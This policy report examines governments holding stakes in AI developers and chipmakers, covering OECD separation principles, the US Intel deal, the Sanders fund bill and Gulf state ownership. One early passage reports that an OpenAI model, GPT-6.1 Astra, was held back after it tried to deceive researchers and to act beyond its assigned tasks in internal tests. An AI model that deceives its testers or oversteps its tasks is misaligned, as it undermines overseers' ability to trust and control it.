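# Independent oversight of AI developers in which the government holds a stake

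## The state as owner, regulator, customer and promoter

Governments own all or part of many power utilities, railways, telephone networks, oil producers and banks, and they usually regulate those industries too. They may also come to own part of AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that the United States government already holds shares in 40 companies, including 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to US public funds.

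A state that holds a stake in an AI developer deals with the company in four roles. As owner, it gains when the shares rise. As regulator, it sets rules for the company and punishes breaches. As customer, it buys the company's products for its tax offices, hospitals and armed forces. As promoter, it helps the industry grow, for instance with subsidies, cheap power or friendly legislation. All four roles are ordinary for a state, but they can call for different decisions on the same facts.

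### A model that failed its safety tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, relayed reports that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests and to act beyond the tasks they gave it. Press accounts differ on how final the decision was. Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026) describes a slower rollout while OpenAI builds stronger protections.

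OpenAI made that decision itself. Suppose the US government had owned 5 percent of the company and the test results had been less clear, so that competent people could disagree about them.

As owner, the state loses money when a flagship product is delayed, because rivals pick up the customers and the shares may fall. A patient owner also has a reason for caution, since a disaster after launch would cost far more. As regulator, the state has to ask only whether the evidence of safety is good enough, and if it is not, lost sales are no reason to approve the release. As customer, the state has conflicting interests. Gangwar notes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, which is what a short-staffed agency would want, but the model would then be working unsupervised in that agency's own files. As promoter, the state worries about foreign competitors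 and about the headlines when a national champion withdraws its best product.

When one minister represents the state as owner, regulator, customer and promoter of an AI developer, the minister can settle conflicts between those roles quickly and privately. Outsiders then can't tell whether the test results or the share price decided the matter. Four separate bodies would have to argue over these conflicts, which would leave a record.

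The government's role as regulator is still partly hypothetical, because the federal framework for testing the most advanced models is voluntary. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had still not published it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That role may grow. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, another leading developer, announced a six-week delay to the company's newest model. He also suggested that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to determine when a pause is warranted, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A government that owned shares in Anthropic would then be making decisions that affect the value of those shares.

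The pressure can come from the company too. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a small public stake could serve an AI company as political insurance, cheaper than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Kalash fears that a state with shares will investigate the company less aggressively and hesitate to impose liability rules on it. This prediction, based on incentives, is plausible, but Kalash gives no example of it happening with an AI company.

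### Kinds of stake

A government stake can take several forms, which differ in how much money the state stands to gain or lose and how much influence it has over what the company does. People often confuse the two.

A **passive stake** is a holding without a board seat or special information rights, whose votes the state has largely committed in advance, for example by promising to vote with the board. The state has money at risk but very little influence over the company. A controlling stake, at the other end of the range, makes the business a state-controlled company. The usual reference for where control begins is the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024), a standard for state-owned enterprises from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy market economies. It says the state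 controls a company if it is the ultimate owner of most of the voting rights or has an equivalent degree of control by other means. The power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive can be enough, as can a veto over matters that confer decisive influence. Ordinary regulation normally does not count as control, however much it constrains the business.

A **golden share** lets its holder veto specified decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, regardless of the share's size. The holder can therefore have a lot of influence over a company with almost no financial stake in it. Under the OECD's definition, whether a golden share amounts to control depends on how extensive its powers are.

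Share options, called warrants when the company itself issues them, give the state the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The state has no votes until it uses that right, but the option gains value when the share price rises. A government holding options therefore has a financial interest in the company's success without appearing on the list of shareholders.

The last form concerns who holds the shares, and a state can combine it with any of the others. The **holding body** may be a ministry, or a public fund with its own managers and a duty to earn a return. Kalash prefers a fund kept separate from the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them, with its voting rights capped or suspended. The OECD takes a partly similar approach. Its definition excludes companies in which the state has assigned the voting rights and holds its interest through asset managers or pension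 funds, provided the state does not otherwise control them.

When the state owns shares in an AI developer, its financial interest can make the regulator lenient, and its voting rights can let a minister interfere in the company. Giving up the voting rights addresses the interference but leaves the financial interest in place.

### The arm's-length principle

Under the **arm's-length principle**, the state keeps its role as owner separate from its role as regulator, and ministers do not direct the company's daily business.

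The public body that holds the state's shares in an AI developer should have no power over the body that regulates it. A legal requirement to place ownership and regulation in different public bodies is called **structural separation**. It achieves little unless the regulator is also independent, meaning that ministers cannot order or reverse its decisions or dismiss its heads at will.

The second separation is between ministers and management. Ministers may help choose the board and tell it in general terms what the state expects, but they may not intervene in management decisions, for example by asking the chief executive for a launch before an election.

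The third is between commercial aims and public-policy aims. A state may want its AI company to do unprofitable things, such as serving public hospitals at cost. It should then disclose this publicly and account for the expense, so that outsiders can distinguish a policy from a business failure or a favour.

A government can separate its roles in some ways but not in others. For example, a state fund that owns shares in an AI developer may leave all management decisions to the company but still answer to the minister who appoints the regulator.

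The phrase "arm's length" comes from British arts funding, where it had a narrower meaning. *Keynes's Legacy* (Upchurch, 2011) traces the idea to the University Grants Committee of 1919, in which a part-time chairman and ten senior academics divided Treasury money among the universities and acted as a buffer between them and the government. The economist John Maynard Keynes knew the committee's work from both the Treasury and Cambridge. In 1926 he recommended "semi-autonomous bodies within the State", free to pursue the public good as they understood it but subject in the last resort to Parliament. He applied the model to the Arts Council of Great Britain in the 1940s, though the principle only got its name in the 1970s. In 1992 a minister told Parliament that it had been central to arts funding since the Arts Council began, and defined it as the principle that governments "distance themselves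 from decisions on the funding of individual arts organisations" (Hansard, 1992).

The separate tax rule of the same name requires companies in one group to price their dealings with each other as unrelated companies would.

Two details of this history matter for companies. First, the distance was never complete, because the Chancellor of the Exchequer appointed the members of the University Grants Committee. Upchurch cites critics who think arm's length is better described as an ideal than as a principle. Second, the arts version covers only one of the three separations, keeping ministers out of particular decisions. An arts council gives out grants and does not own a theatre whose safety inspector reports to the same minister.

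The Institute for Government (2010), a London think tank, proposed three classes of British public body, with different degrees of independence from ministers depending on the body's job. Some, such as the Electoral Commission, would answer to Parliament instead of ministers. Regulators and watchdogs would have protection against ministerial interference. Bodies in the third class, including the Arts Council, would have some discretion but would work within a ministry's strategy. Under this scheme, a regulator needs more distance from ministers than the Arts Council, for which the British coined the phrase "arm's length".

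### What the OECD asks of owners, boards and regulators

The Guidelines are the closest thing to an international standard in this area. The OECD first issued them in 2005, revised them in 2015, and adopted the current edition in May 2024.

A government should publish a policy explaining why it owns companies at all, and why it owns each one. A single body should exercise the state's rights as shareholder or, failing that, co-ordinate the ministries that do. That body should set broad expectations, leave the company "full operational autonomy" to meet them, keep accurate records of its communications with the company, and disclose the kinds of decision on which it may give instructions. It should get no more information than its shares entitle it to, and it should answer to the legislature for how it behaves as an owner. The OECD recommends that governments use golden shares only where strictly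 necessary to protect essential public interests, such as public security, and only in proportion to that purpose.

The OECD warns against political meddling, but also against ownership so passive that the company's insiders end up serving themselves. It wants the state to vote its shares, or at least explain why it has not, and to be "informed and active" even as a minority shareholder. Kalash's proposal for AI departs from this advice by making the state's stake passive by design. Both want to keep politics out of the company, but the OECD relies on a professional owner to do it and Kalash on a passive one. A passive owner cannot misuse its votes, but it also cannot use them to remove a board that ignores the company's own safety tests.

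In the OECD's scheme, the board stands between the state and the company's managers. It should include independent members and have the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The state should remove directors only for good cause, not because a new government has taken office. Ministers, heads of regulatory agencies, and politicians who can materially influence the company's operating conditions should not sit on the board. Civil servants may sit on it if they qualify on merit, but they should take no part in regulatory decisions about the company.

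Guideline III.A is the central text for regulators. It calls for "a clear separation" between ownership and other state functions that may influence the company's market, especially regulation and policy-making. The commentary describes a state that is both a major market player and an arbitrator. It extends the separation to any part of the state that might be a main client or supplier of the company, which covers the state's role as customer. The role of promoter is covered only indirectly, under policy-making. Under Guideline III.E, state-owned companies should not be exempt from laws or their enforcement, and under III.B, competitors and others should be able to challenge both the company and its state owner in court.

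The Guidelines give less detail on the regulator itself. Two of their seven chapters deal with the state as owner and with boards, but none is devoted to how a regulator should be set up, including who appoints its head, who funds it and who can overrule it. III.A is also mainly meant to protect fair competition between state-owned and private companies. Its argument applies fairly easily to safety, since a regulator that would spare a state company a fine might also spare it a recall, but this goes beyond the text.

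The Guidelines are also not binding. Governments that adhere to them undertake to "take due account" of them, and the OECD concedes that implementation "still varies considerably between jurisdictions". The Guidelines apply only to companies that the state owns or controls, so a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would fall outside them unless something else, such as a shareholders' agreement, gave the government a controlling influence. They also normally exclude companies that the state takes over for a fixed period in a bankruptcy.

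The case for III.A is an argument about conflicting interests, and it includes no measurements of what happens when a state ignores III.A. States have owned telephone companies, oil fields, reactors, banks and car makers under many different arrangements, some close to the Guidelines and some far from them. The open questions are which separations changed what regulators and companies did, and whether those separations held when a government badly wanted to break them.

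## Stakes that governments hold or seek in AI and chip companies

By early December 2026 the United States government owned about a tenth of Intel and had smaller deals with dozens of other companies, but no announced deal had given it shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI developer. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia own AI developers outright. Many of the American stakes in the news have so far only been proposed in a bill, offered in private talks or mentioned to a reporter.

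### Intel

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares to the US Department of Commerce in return for $8.87 billion, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that American companies file with the securities regulator after major events. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a Pentagon chip programme. The government had already promised Intel this money as grants but had not yet paid it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025).

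The deal also discharged most of Intel's obligations under its CHIPS Act grant. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that the deal ended the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. A claw-back lets a government recover its money when a company breaks its promises. The deal left the government with fewer ways to hold Intel to its promises and a much larger interest in the company's share price.

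The US government's stake in Intel carries no board seat and no special information rights, according to Roytburg. The government must vote for the board's nominees and for any proposal the board recommends, and against everything else. It may vote as it likes when a proposal would breach the agreement, hurt Intel's ability to comply with it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could be broad, because the government also subsidises Intel, buys from it and regulates its exports.

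The Commerce Department was to receive 274.6 million Intel shares when the deal closed. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released at one share for each $20 the government pays under the Secure Enclave programme. If the programme ends with money still unpaid, whatever the reason for the non-payment, the government gets half of the remaining shares at no charge and Intel cancels the other half.

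This clause creates a conflict between the government's interests as a customer and as a shareholder. For every two shares in escrow, the government can pay $40 and receive both, or pay nothing and receive one. Paying is the better bargain only when a share is worth more than $40. The Pentagon presumably wants the chips whatever the share price. But Intel traded at about $25 when the parties signed, so the department that owns the shares would have gained by withholding the payments, and had a financial reason to want the programme to fall short. That incentive has since reversed. Roytburg put the value of the whole stake at $42 billion in July 2026, or about $97 a share.

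Commerce also received five-year warrants to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. At the July 2026 share price, using them all would have given the government a gain of roughly $18 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants therefore penalize Intel for selling the factories, which gives the government influence over one of the company's largest business decisions without a vote or a director.

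The department could not sell its shares for the first year. It may now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks places the shares with many investors, so it cannot sell the whole block to one favoured buyer.

In the same filing, Intel warned investors that the government's interests might differ from those of other shareholders, and that the government's stake, combined with its power over laws and regulations, could limit the company's future deals. It also warned that foreign governments might impose extra rules on the company, which earns 76 percent of its revenue outside the United States. The Commerce Department can amend the agreement on its own to comply with later changes in federal law.

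How freely Intel agreed is now in dispute. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, including with customers. The papers give only the company's side, and the full meeting notes remain under seal. If the papers are accurate, the department used the government's influence as a promoter and customer to obtain a government stake in Intel.

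### The wider American portfolio

Counts of the government's other stakes vary with the date and with what each counter includes. Hillman's (2026) *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, listed 39 deals worth $27.7 billion on 30 July 2026. Four days earlier, Roytburg had counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. On 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* counted companies instead of deals.

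The number of government stakes is uncertain partly because some of the deals appear to be unfinished. Roytburg notes that nine agreements with quantum computing firms, which the Commerce Department announced in a single week, are closer to term sheets (outlines of deals not yet completed) than to signed contracts. The government also publishes no single register that would settle the number.

The Department of Commerce leads Hillman's list with 24 deals, followed by the Department of Defense with nine, the Development Finance Corporation (the government's development bank) with six and the Department of Energy with two. These add up to 41, more than the number of deals on the list, presumably because some deals involve two agencies. Most of the sectors on the list, such as critical minerals, energy and logistics, are not closely related to AI. Intel accounts for nearly a third of the money.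 The portfolio also includes $400 million in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, and a golden share in US Steel.

These deals matter for AI mainly as precedents. In about a year and a half, the government went from owning almost no company shares to negotiating for them regularly, and it usually placed the shares with departments that had other business with the companies. The clearest case is the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 and later lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). If an AI developer signed a deal like Intel's, the government's shares would go to the same department.

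### Proposals for a stake in AI developers

OpenAI raised the idea of public ownership before any reports that it had offered its own shares. Its plan *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published earlier in 2026, suggested a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Such a fund could buy shares on the open market, so a company can support one without committing to give away its own.

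In June President Donald Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes. According to Roll Call, he spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". Vice President JD Vance also said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake, according to Tom's Hardware (*Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go, according to Newsquawk's *US admin officials weighed how to structure government stakes*, which summarises reporting by the news site Semafor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the government seeds for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. The choice matters for oversight because shares in children's accounts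 could leave the government with no votes and no direct gain from a rising price, though millions of families would still want the price to rise. A fund would keep both the votes and the gains in public hands.

Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* said a government stake would probably never happen and expected AI companies to keep speaking against the idea when asked. But it suggested that Trump might use pressure, and that the export controls on Anthropic could be a step towards government equity.

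On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake, citing two people familiar with the talks. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI, its rivals and the White House did not immediately respond to questions (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). The accounts do not specify the stake's voting rights, and it was unclear whether other AI companies would agree to hand over similar stakes.

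The timing fits Kalash's argument that a small public stake can serve as political insurance. Reuters notes that a week earlier OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Days before that, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, and Washington lifted its restrictions only two days before the Financial Times story. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes uncertainty about regulation expensive. However, nothing in the report shows that OpenAI asked for lighter treatment in exchange for a stake.

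Anthropic's position is less clear. In July a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about sharing the gains from AI mainly through taxes. He suggested financing a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentioned universal capital accounts as another route, according to Roll Call's quotations from the essay. Anthropic has also proposed a sovereign wealth fund, according to the findings of a Senate bill, which cite the proposal as support. The proposal is general and gives little indication of whether Anthropic would accept the bill's method of filling such a fund.

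### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced that bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in their own shares, which would leave a public fund owning half of each company.

The company would have to issue new shares. If it had 100 million shares outstanding, it would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The government would receive the same mix of share classes as already existed, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Later share issues, including stock paid to employees, would trigger further tax to keep the public's portion at half. The penalty for underpaying uses a rate of 60 percent, which would give the government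 a clear majority.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. The bill's definition of AI covers AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, so the tax would reach chipmakers as well as developers. A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days. The bill calls this split "structural separation", but it does not mean separating owner from regulator.

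A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from the House Speaker's lists. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, could own no shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years afterwards. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules would protect the commission substantially from a president, but less from a party that controls both chambers, because its leaders would write all the lists.

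Fortune (2026) described a first outline of the bill with equal board seats and the power to block harmful decisions. The final text has no separate veto and no guaranteed number of seats. Instead, it directs the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow.

With half the votes, the fund could still defeat any proposal that needs a majority, and it could probably decide most board elections because other shareholders seldom vote as a block. That would make the business state-controlled in practice. But shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release an AI model. To stop a release, the commission would have to work through its directors. If they held only half the board seats, they could block a motion to release the model but could not pass one ordering the managers to wait.

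The bill would require those directors to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this conflicts with the company's financial interests, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. Sanders told reporters that the commission could work to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job losses. Under the arm's-length principle, the state would set such aims openly from outside the company and leave the decisions to management. The bill would instead have the owner pursue them through the board, and it creates no separate safety regulator.

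The fund would also give the public a financial interest in the companies' success. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, proposes to begin with an annual payment worth 5 percent of the fund, which is about $350 billion a year, or more than $1,000 per person. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to collect $350 billion. The commission's budget would also come from the fund, so a safety decision that lowered share prices could shrink both the public's payments and the assets that pay for the commission.

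Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Nvidia

The idea of a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, is less developed still. Reuters' *US not eyeing stake in Nvidia, Treasury Secretary Bessent says* (2025) reports Bessent saying in August 2025 that Nvidia did not need financial support and that a stake was "not on the table". But on 24 November 2026 Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about it and that it was "probably not too late". *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the interview and relays a Semafor report of 1 December in which senior White House officials said people should take the president's interest seriously. Trump had not raised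 the matter with Nvidia, and nobody had disclosed how large a stake would be or where the money would come from.

The cabinet appears divided over a federal stake in Nvidia. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) identifies the official as Bessent. His 2025 objection would still apply, since Nvidia is highly profitable and needs no rescue. The government also lacks the leverage it had over Intel, which was waiting for grants. Primack argues that Trump has different leverage over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump has been defending Huang's reinstatement, according to *Trump Serious About Nvidia Stake* (Political Wire, 2026).

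A government stake in Nvidia would create a conflict of interest involving more companies than a stake in one developer would. Nvidia sells to nearly all of the leading developers, so the government would gain when they bought more chips. A rule that slowed the training of large models would reduce the value of the government's shares, even if the government owned no part of any company the rule covered.

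### The Gulf states and France

In Abu Dhabi the state builds AI models itself. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. The institute has no outside shareholders, so rules about how the state should vote its shares do not apply.

Abu Dhabi also invests in other countries' developers through MGX, a technology fund that it launched in March 2024 with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and the AI company G42 as founding partners. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and was among the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. OpenAI therefore already had a foreign government among its investors when it reportedly offered shares to the US government. MGX's chairman at its launch was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security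 adviser of the United Arab Emirates. He also chaired the council that Abu Dhabi had created two months earlier to set its AI policy.

Other state funds have also bought stakes in American developers. The investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025 included the Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. These governments do not regulate Anthropic in the United States, so their stakes do not create the conflict that a U.S. government stake would. However, they set the rules for Anthropic's products in their own countries and may also be its customers.

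Saudi Arabia's main AI developer is Humain, which the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched in May 2025. Humain develops Arabic-language models, builds data centres and sells AI services. In October 2025 the fund and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, signed a non-binding outline under which Aramco would take a significant minority stake in Humain and the fund would keep the majority. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs Humain, the fund that owns it and the Saudi Data and AI Authority, the government's agency for AI. This arrangement leaves little of the separation between ownership and regulation that the OECD's guidelines recommend.

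France has taken a much smaller stake. Bpifrance, a public investment bank owned equally by the French state and the public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, is one of many investors in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. It invested again in September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Bpifrance's job is to help French companies grow, so it both owns part of Mistral and promotes it. Mistral has not published the size of Bpifrance's stake, but private investors supplied most of the money.

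The table lists stakes that governments have taken or agreed to take. The figures for the Gulf states, Singapore and France date from the announcements described above.

| Company or institute | Government holder | Size of stake | Votes and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State-controlled developers** | | | |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi, through its Advanced Technology Research Council | Entirely public | Part of a government body |
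| Humain | Saudi Arabia, through the Public Investment Fund | Majority; Aramco may take a minority | The crown prince chairs the board |
| **Developers with a small state holding** | | | |
| OpenAI | Abu Dhabi, through MGX | Undisclosed minority | No board seat announced |
| Anthropic | Qatar and Singapore, through their investment funds | Undisclosed minorities | No board seats announced |
| Mistral | France, through Bpifrance | Undisclosed minority | Voting terms undisclosed |
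| **Chipmaker with a small state holding** | | | |
| Intel | United States, through the Commerce Department | About 9.9 percent, part of it in escrow | No board seat; votes mostly with the board |

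## How ownership changes a regulator's decisions, and by how much

When a government owns part of a company, it receives a larger share of that company's profits, and the increase is easy to calculate. Let *t* be the tax rate on profits and *s* the fraction of the company that the state owns. From each dollar of profit the state first takes *t* in tax. The shareholders own the remaining 1 − *t*, and the state's portion of that is *s*(1 − *t*). In total the state gets

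*t* + *s*(1 − *t*).

The US federal tax rate on company profits is 21 percent. If the government also held the 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered in July 2026, it would receive about 25 cents of each dollar of OpenAI's profit instead of 21.

Even a small stake gives the government a reason to favour one company over its rivals, which tax does not. The government already takes a much larger share of every regulated company's profits through tax, and regulators still fine companies. But suppose a regulator delays a model and the customers go to an American rival, which earns the same profit on them and pays the same tax. Tax revenue does not change, so the government loses only what it would have earned on its shares. That is about 4 cents per dollar of profit with a 5 percent stake and about 40 cents with a 50 percent stake.

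The table extends the illustration to stakes of other sizes, on the assumption that a foreign rival pays no US tax and that the company cannot deduct a fine from its taxable profit.

| Government stake | Government's loss when $1 of profit moves to a foreign rival | Government's loss when $1 of profit moves to a domestic rival | Government's net gain from a $1 fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 cents | 0 | 100 cents |
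| 5 percent | 25.0 cents | 4.0 cents | 95 cents |
| 10 percent | 28.9 cents | 7.9 cents | 90 cents |
| 50 percent | 60.5 cents | 39.5 cents | 50 cents |
| 100 percent | 100 cents | 79.0 cents | 0 |

The last column follows because a fine lowers the company's value by the amount of the fine. A government that owns half the company loses 50 cents on its shares for every dollar it collects. If it owns the whole company, it moves the dollar from one public account to another.

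A safety decision also involves possible harm to the public. Suppose that delaying a model would move $2 billion of profit to domestic rivals, and that releasing it now carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million. A government without shares loses nothing by waiting. With a 5 percent stake it loses $79 million, which is less than the expected damage, so it should still wait. With a 50 percent stake it loses $790 million. A government that cared only about money would approve the release at any stake above about 6.3 percent.

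These inputs are invented, and the threshold changes with them. If the $2 billion went to foreign rivals instead, a government with no shares would still lose $420 million in tax, far more than the expected damage. A 5 percent stake would raise that loss only to $499 million. When the concern is foreign competition, tax revenue gives the government a much stronger reason for leniency than a small stake does.

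The calculation probably understates how much a small stake matters to politicians, because many AI developers do not yet make a profit and so pay little profit tax. Most of the tax the government can expect from them would come later, while the value of its shares changes every day. If a company worth $1 trillion lost a tenth of its value after a regulator's decision, a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion on paper within hours, and newspapers could report the figure. But that is only about a thousandth of what the US government collects in a year, so if small stakes do change regulation, money is unlikely to be the main reason.

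### How the owner's interest reaches the regulator

Dividends from the government's stake go to the treasury or to a fund, not to the officials who decide whether the company has broken the rules. The stake can affect these officials' decisions only if someone who cares about the company can influence them, or if they anticipate what that person wants.

In *The National Regulatory Structure Against the Background of the European Regulatory System*, Veith describes several such routes in European telecommunications. Governments drafted the laws that set the regulators' powers, took part in choosing the regulators' leaders, held shares in the old telephone monopolies and gave grants for new networks. Veith concludes that this mixture of roles strongly affected how competition developed, but the paper does not measure the effect. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state was still a major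 shareholder, helped pay for the paper. Veith also sets out the argument that governments may want to combine these roles so they can steer investment in networks as a whole, because good networks benefit many other industries. Supporters of a national AI strategy could make the same case.

Politicians can gain from a company's success in ways that the formula leaves out. Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), in *Reluctant regulation*, point out that extra dividends let a government avoid raising taxes or cutting spending, which is worth more to a minister than the sum itself. A government may also want to build up a national champion. A minister who has presented a stake as a good deal for the public will be embarrassed if the regulator then stops the company's main product. After an accident, voters could blame the government as both owner and regulator, which gives it a reason to be strict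 beforehand but also a reason to keep quiet about a problem that has already occurred.

The company can start the process itself by appealing to politicians. Wilson and Rachal (1977) argued in *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* that even an efficient and responsive agency may fail when its job is to change the behaviour of another agency. Public agencies have allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, so an agency that dislikes a rule can seek an exemption with little effort and a good chance of getting it. "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," they wrote (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro, 2016, *When Governments Regulate Governments*). In their view, people who wanted more regulation might have to leave the running of businesses in private hands.

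The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, is the usual example. While building the Tellico Dam, it resisted two federal environmental laws, lost a series of administrative and court disputes over them, and then won an exemption through legislation.

Konisky and Teodoro developed this idea into a more precise theory. An operator compares the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. A public operator often finds it harder to raise the money for compliance, because elected officials must approve higher charges or new spending. It also has less to fear from a violation, because it rarely loses customers or faces closure and has a better chance of overturning a penalty.

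The regulator weighs the harm from tolerating a violation against what it stands to lose by punishing it. Konisky and Teodoro assume that the harm is the same whoever commits the violation. But the regulator has more to lose when the operator is public, because a legislature or court is more likely to reverse the punishment, which wastes the regulator's work and leaves the violation unpunished. Regulators may also depend on the operator's services or think of its managers as colleagues. On this theory, a regulator can become lenient without any minister ordering it to, by avoiding cases it expects to lose.

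An AI developer in which the state owns 5 percent would lack most features of a public agency, since it would still seek profit, raise private capital and lose customers to competitors. But like the Tennessee Valley Authority, it would have a sympathetic audience in government. Private AI companies already lobby ministers, so the relevant comparison is with a company that has lobbyists but no state shareholder.

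### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator for pollution and drinking water. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. They chose these industries because public and private operators do nearly the same work in them. They adjusted for the operator's size, its earlier violations and penalties, local incomes and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

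In the table, "statistically significant" means that a gap of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators' violations** | | |
| Out of compliance with air rules during the year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violator of air rules | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
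| Violations of drinking-water health standards | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29 percent more | Yes |
| **Regulators' response to violators** | | |
| Any punitive measure under air rules | 1 percent less likely | No |
| Financial penalty under air rules | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action under drinking-water rules | 3 percent less likely | No |

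Several of these percentages represent small absolute differences, because most operators obey the rules most of the time. Each of the two gaps in air violations is about one percentage point. The gap in health violations is 0.02 a year, so a public water utility would commit about one more than a private utility every 50 years. The gap in testing and reporting is larger, at roughly one extra violation every five or six years. It may also be the better measure of management, because a utility controls whether it takes its samples but can breach a health standard because its river is dirty.

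Only the lower half of the table measures what regulators did, and only one of its three gaps is statistically significant: public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules were about five percentage points less likely to pay a fine. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the drinking-water gap is still evidence of leniency because their data cover nearly the whole population of large utilities in the country. This is not very convincing, because they say in the same article that significance tests help separate real patterns from the randomness in how violations and penalties occur, and complete records do not remove that randomness. Teodoro and Konisky's (2015) shorter account for policymakers, in *Environmental Regulation*, lists all seven gaps together without mentioning that two of them could easily be chance.

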